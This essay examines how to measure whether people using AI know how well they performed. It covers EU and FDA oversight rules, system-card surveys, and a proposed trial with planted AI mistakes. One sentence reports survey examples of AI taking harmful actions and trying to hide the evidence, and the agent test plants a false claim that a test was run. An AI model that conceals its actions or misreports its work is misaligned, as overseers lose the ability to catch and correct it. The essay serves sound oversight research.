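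Article 14 prescribes a specific check in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it (with some exceptions for police and border control). The second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of false matches independently, only 9% will get past both. But a false match that convinces one person will often convince the other, so the share that gets past both could be much closer to 30%.

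The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation also softened a duty on AI literacy, so companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and only have to take measures to support that understanding. However, the Commission has to write guidelines on applying Article 14, and these could include a measure of users' self-knowledge.

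US medical regulators come closer to measuring whether people know how well they performed with AI. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. When a device assists a clinician, the FDA may want to know how well the two perform together, compared with the clinician alone. For medical images, companies usually test this with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the AI. The FDA also recommends testing whether users can understand and apply the AI's output, and warns that they may not be able to check its recommendations easily.

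But these recommendations don't cover whether clinicians know which of their own readings are likely to be wrong. The FDA mentions research in which summaries of a model's performance and limits increased users' trust. More trust is an improvement only if the device is reliable enough to justify it, and accuracy alone can't show whether clinicians trust the device on the right cases.

The FDA's draft is non-binding, and the agency has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper on that subject (FDA, 2026). The paper would base scrutiny on a device's autonomy and the harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework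 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It suggests that tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians, because people without medical expertise may not recognise errors.

But expertise only roughly predicts this ability. The German estate agents in an earlier experiment priced flats for a living and were still 43 points overconfident.

Some medical software doesn't have to go through these tests. Under US law, software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note on updated FDA guidance, reports that the FDA now discusses automation bias under this condition. The exemption therefore depends partly on clinicians noticing when they need to look more closely, but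 developers of exempt software don't have to show the FDA that clinicians notice.

### What AI companies report

Some system cards, which developers release with new models to describe their testing, already report how much users believe AI helps them. METR points out that the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of how much AI helped staff, each with fewer than 20 people. The card for Claude Mythos used a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat app.

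Small surveys are imprecise. With 18 people, a 95% interval for the median answer runs from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest. A larger survey narrows this range but doesn't correct an error that most respondents share. If staff at a company tend to believe that AI helps them 1.5 times as much as it does, asking 130 of them instead of 18 will still produce an estimate about 1.5 times the true value.

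Surveys also can't count mistakes that nobody noticed. METR's survey of technical workers collected examples of AI taking harmful actions and trying to hide the evidence. Those examples can only include cases where the AI failed to hide the evidence.

Human uplift trials are a better place to measure whether people know how well they performed. They compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they already include the control group needed to show what AI caused. METR's 2025 trial with programmers was one of these, and asking them one extra question was enough to show that they were wrong about AI's effect on their speed.

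### Why accuracy tests aren't enough

Suppose an insurer is choosing between two AI systems for assessing claims. The first is right 94% of the time, but its mistakes look so much like its right answers that staff catch only 10% of them, so 5.4% of final decisions are wrong. The second is right 90% of the time, but staff catch 60% of its mistakes, so 4% of final decisions are wrong. A test of the AI alone would favour the first system, even though using it leads to more wrong decisions.

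This can happen outside invented examples. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which improving an AI model made people perform worse when working with it. Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that merging formulas lose part of what a person knows. The proof doesn't cover people reading a chatbot's answer, but it is another reason to test the person and the AI together as well as separately.

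Human oversight also depends on people knowing when to check, because an overseer who rechecked everything would save no time by using AI. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

Suppose an AI gets five cases in 100 wrong and she has time to recheck ten. If she picks them at random, she will find half a mistake on average. If she always feels least sure of the wrong ones, she will find all five. With an AUC of 0.62, the average for ChatGPT users in the law-school experiments, she would find about one. (This assumes that her confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers.)

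A standard measure would also make it easier to compare remedies. Daniela Fernandes, quoted by Aalto University, calls for AI platforms that encourage people to reflect on their thinking. Developers of such a platform will need to show that it works better than other remedies, which is hard while researchers test each one with different measures on different tasks.

Researchers already have many tests of how well AI models assess their own knowledge, and the survey of language models' metacognition by Liu and colleagues has a section on such benchmarks. These tests are useful, but a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong helps users only if they notice its warnings and act on them.

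### Objections to a standard measure

A test result may hold only for the task and kind of user tested. People overestimated their scores on law-school questions and underestimated them on fractions, with and without AI. Medical regulators deal with this problem by testing a device with its intended users on its intended task. A general chatbot has many uses, so its developer would have to choose several common ones to test, and should announce them before testing begins.

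Without safeguards, a developer could choose tasks that make its product look better. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of two phone apps that detect skin disease using the same diagnostic model. One app appears more accurate because it rejects more photos as low quality, including some that are only difficult. The FDA recommends reporting how many photos an app rejects and recalculating its accuracy as if it had failed on all of them. A similar check would be useful in studies of users, where uneven exclusions can also distort comparisons. This may have happened in Study 2 of Fernandes and colleagues.

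The results can also change when the AI improves, because overestimation can disappear even if people are no better at judging their performance. Developers can avoid this by showing people a fixed set of AI answers with a chosen share of mistakes. They should still report how well people judge their work with the actual product, since that is what affects users, but the fixed set is better for comparing versions.

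Developers could also game a measure of overestimation. Suppose a banner had warned the ChatGPT users in Study 2 not to trust the AI, and each user had lowered their self-estimate and their confidence in every answer by 19 percentage points, enough to cancel their average overestimation. Their AUC would still have been 0.62, so they would have been no better at finding mistakes. They might also have rejected more of the AI's right answers. The banner would still have improved the developer's score on overestimation, which is a good reason never to use that measure alone.

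Whether people know how well they performed matters most when someone else will act on their work and can still correct it. A doctor who writes "probably pneumonia, but I'm not sure" may prompt a colleague to order another scan, whereas a doctor who is certain won't. Critics could reasonably say that the number of mistakes in the finished work matters more than what people think of it, and a hospital's count of wrong diagnoses is closer to what patients care about. But that count treats a tentative wrong diagnosis the same as a confident one. Only the final error rate matters when nobody else will look at the work again and the user has no chance to recheck it.

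This objection is harder to dismiss because no remedy has yet clearly improved people's decisions by helping them judge their own performance. A developer might prevent more mistakes by spending its money on a more accurate model than by spending it on improving that judgment.

People who direct AI agents may have no individual answers to rate, because an agent might work for hours and return a finished program. They can still estimate the chance that the program meets a fixed standard, such as passing tests they haven't seen or satisfying an independent reviewer. If 260 people each did this for five jobs, researchers could compare 1,300 estimates with the results. That would be enough to measure the group's average overconfidence reasonably well, though not any one person's.

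### A test that would work

A good test would randomly assign people to answer the same 40 questions with or without AI. The questions should resemble the system's intended use, and the participants should resemble its intended users. Participants would give the probability that each answer is right, estimate their total score, and choose eight answers they would want to recheck. A few people in each group would skip the ratings, to check whether being asked about confidence makes people more careful.

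For the group with AI, researchers would prepare the AI's answers in advance and plant four mistakes, so that the AI is right 90% of the time. The mistakes should be ones the system has made, since invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. Researchers could run the system repeatedly to collect both a right and a wrong answer to many of the questions, then choose at random which four questions each person sees answered wrongly. This would separate the effect of a wrong answer from that of a hard question.

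The test would produce three main results:

| Result | How to calculate it | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Average stated probability minus the share of answers that are right | Whether people can find their mistakes |
| AUC | How often a right answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one | General overconfidence, and mistakes that people corrected |
| Undetected-error rate | Share of planted mistakes that people hand in and don't choose to recheck | Right answers that people wrongly rejected |

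Everyone chooses exactly eight answers to recheck, so a blanket warning can't lower the undetected-error rate just by making people doubt everything. Someone who accepted all the AI's answers and picked eight at random would leave, on average, 80% of the planted mistakes undetected. The accuracy of the finished work should be reported with the three results, because it would show whether people had rejected too many right answers.

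The share of people in the group without AI who get each question right would show which planted mistakes people with AI could reasonably be expected to notice.

Testers also have to combine the undetected-error rate with how often the AI fails in practice. If users miss 70% of planted mistakes and the real system is wrong 2% of the time, about 1.4% of its answers would be undetected mistakes. The true figure might be higher, because people may be less watchful when mistakes are rare.

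Afterwards, both groups would answer 20 new questions without AI and estimate their scores, which would test Koch's decoupling proposal. Employers could repeat this unaided test after several months. For a different purpose, METR has considered taking AI away from randomly chosen survey respondents for a month. An employer that did this could compare workers' beliefs about their unaided work with how they actually did that month.

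Testing an agent would require a copy of the workplace in which its actions have no real effects. Researchers could plant a mistake in the agent's final report, such as a false claim that it had run a test, and see whether the person using the agent approved the work.

### How many people it would take

Study 2 by Fernandes and colleagues gives a basis for planning. Multiplying the standard error of each group's average overestimation by the square root of the group's size gives the spread between individuals, as a standard deviation. The group with ChatGPT is on the left:

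$$0.208\times\sqrt{245}\approx 3.26 \qquad\qquad 0.331\times\sqrt{207}\approx 4.76$$

So people differed a great deal in how far off they were, especially those working alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ questions between the groups, at the usual threshold for significance, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(3.26^2+4.76^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

people. The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance.

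| Difference in overestimation, out of 20 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 questions | 65 |
| 1 question | 260 |
| Half a question | 1,050 |

By the same formula, Study 2 had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 questions.

One question out of 20 is five percentage points. Detecting that difference would take more people on a shorter test, because luck has more effect on the scores. On the six-question fractions test in *Designing Against Deskilling*, people's errors in predicting their scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 questions, so it would take about 455 people per group. The proposed 40-question test should need somewhat fewer than 260.

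Comparing AUC between groups also takes a large sample. In the fractions experiment, its standard deviation was about 0.3, so finding a difference of 0.1 would take about 130 people per group with usable scores. But nearly half the participants had no usable score, so each group would need about 240 people. Planted mistakes would leave fewer people without a usable score in the group with AI. If people catch each mistake 30% of the time, fewer than one in 100 will catch all four.

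If 260 people each encountered four planted mistakes, researchers would have 1,040 observations. They could estimate the undetected-error rate with a margin of error of about three percentage points, or slightly more because one person's answers tend to be similar.

The test would take about 880 hours of participants' time, judging by how long people spent on Study 2. Paying them would cost about $13,000 at $15 an hour, or about $130,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid programmers in its first trial. The cost may rise as people become less willing to work without AI.

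Having everyone work both with and without AI, on different questions and in random order, would reduce the number of people needed. If the correlation between a person's overestimation in the two conditions were 0.5, about 140 people in total could be enough, instead of 520. Reader studies of medical images already compare the same clinicians with and without AI. But working with AI first may change how people judge the work they then do alone, which would make the unaided follow-up harder to interpret.

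Individual employers would struggle to run a useful version of this test. A hospital that split 60 doctors into two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about three questions. The hospital could learn more by planting mistakes and counting how many the doctors miss, provided that it used old or invented cases so that no real patient was at risk.

### A pass mark, reporting, or high-stakes testing only

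| Option | Cost | What it would be good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required pass mark | Highest, with a large trial for each new version | Keeping out systems whose mistakes users rarely notice | No evidence on where to set the mark |
| Required reporting | One trial per major version, perhaps added to an existing uplift trial | Comparing systems and learning which results predict harm | People may compare results from different tasks |
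| High-stakes uses only | Fewer trials, but expert participants are expensive | Deciding which cases need a second check | Misses small mistakes that add up across many users |

Anyone setting a pass mark would first have to decide whether to limit how much AI adds to people's overestimation or how much its users overestimate in total. ChatGPT would probably have passed in Study 2 if AI were allowed to add no more than one question, although its users overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions. It would have failed if users were allowed to overestimate by no more than three questions in total, but people working alone would also have exceeded that limit.

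Which systems pass would also depend on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator failed only systems that a trial had shown to cause overestimation, developers would have a reason to run small trials. With 65 people per group, a trial of an AI that really raised overestimation by one question would miss the effect about seven times in ten. If developers instead had to show that the effect was below one question, a system with no effect would fail one time in five, even with 260 people per group.

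Required reporting avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on a single threshold. It would also provide the missing evidence on whether a high undetected-error rate in a test is associated with more harm in use. For general chatbots, developers could sensibly start by adding self-estimates and probability ratings to the uplift trials they already run, and publishing the questions along with the results. Ranking products by these numbers would be a mistake until several developers use the same questions.

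Testing is most worth the effort for high-stakes uses. In medical imaging, companies already recruit clinicians, assemble cases with known answers and compare performance with and without AI. Clinicians in these reader studies often also rate how likely disease is. Companies usually use the ratings to calculate AUC, which measures how well clinicians separate sick patients from healthy ones, but researchers could use the same ratings to measure how well clinicians' certainty separates right readings from wrong ones. The extra work would be mostly analysis.

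The FDA could ask for these tests when it finalises its guidance, and the Commission could do something similar for high-risk systems before the postponed rules apply. The results would help hospitals and other users decide how much checking to require. If clinicians reliably doubt their wrong readings, they can choose which cases to send for a second opinion. If they don't, the hospital should choose the cases another way, such as by rechecking a random sample and every case where a missed mistake could be fatal.
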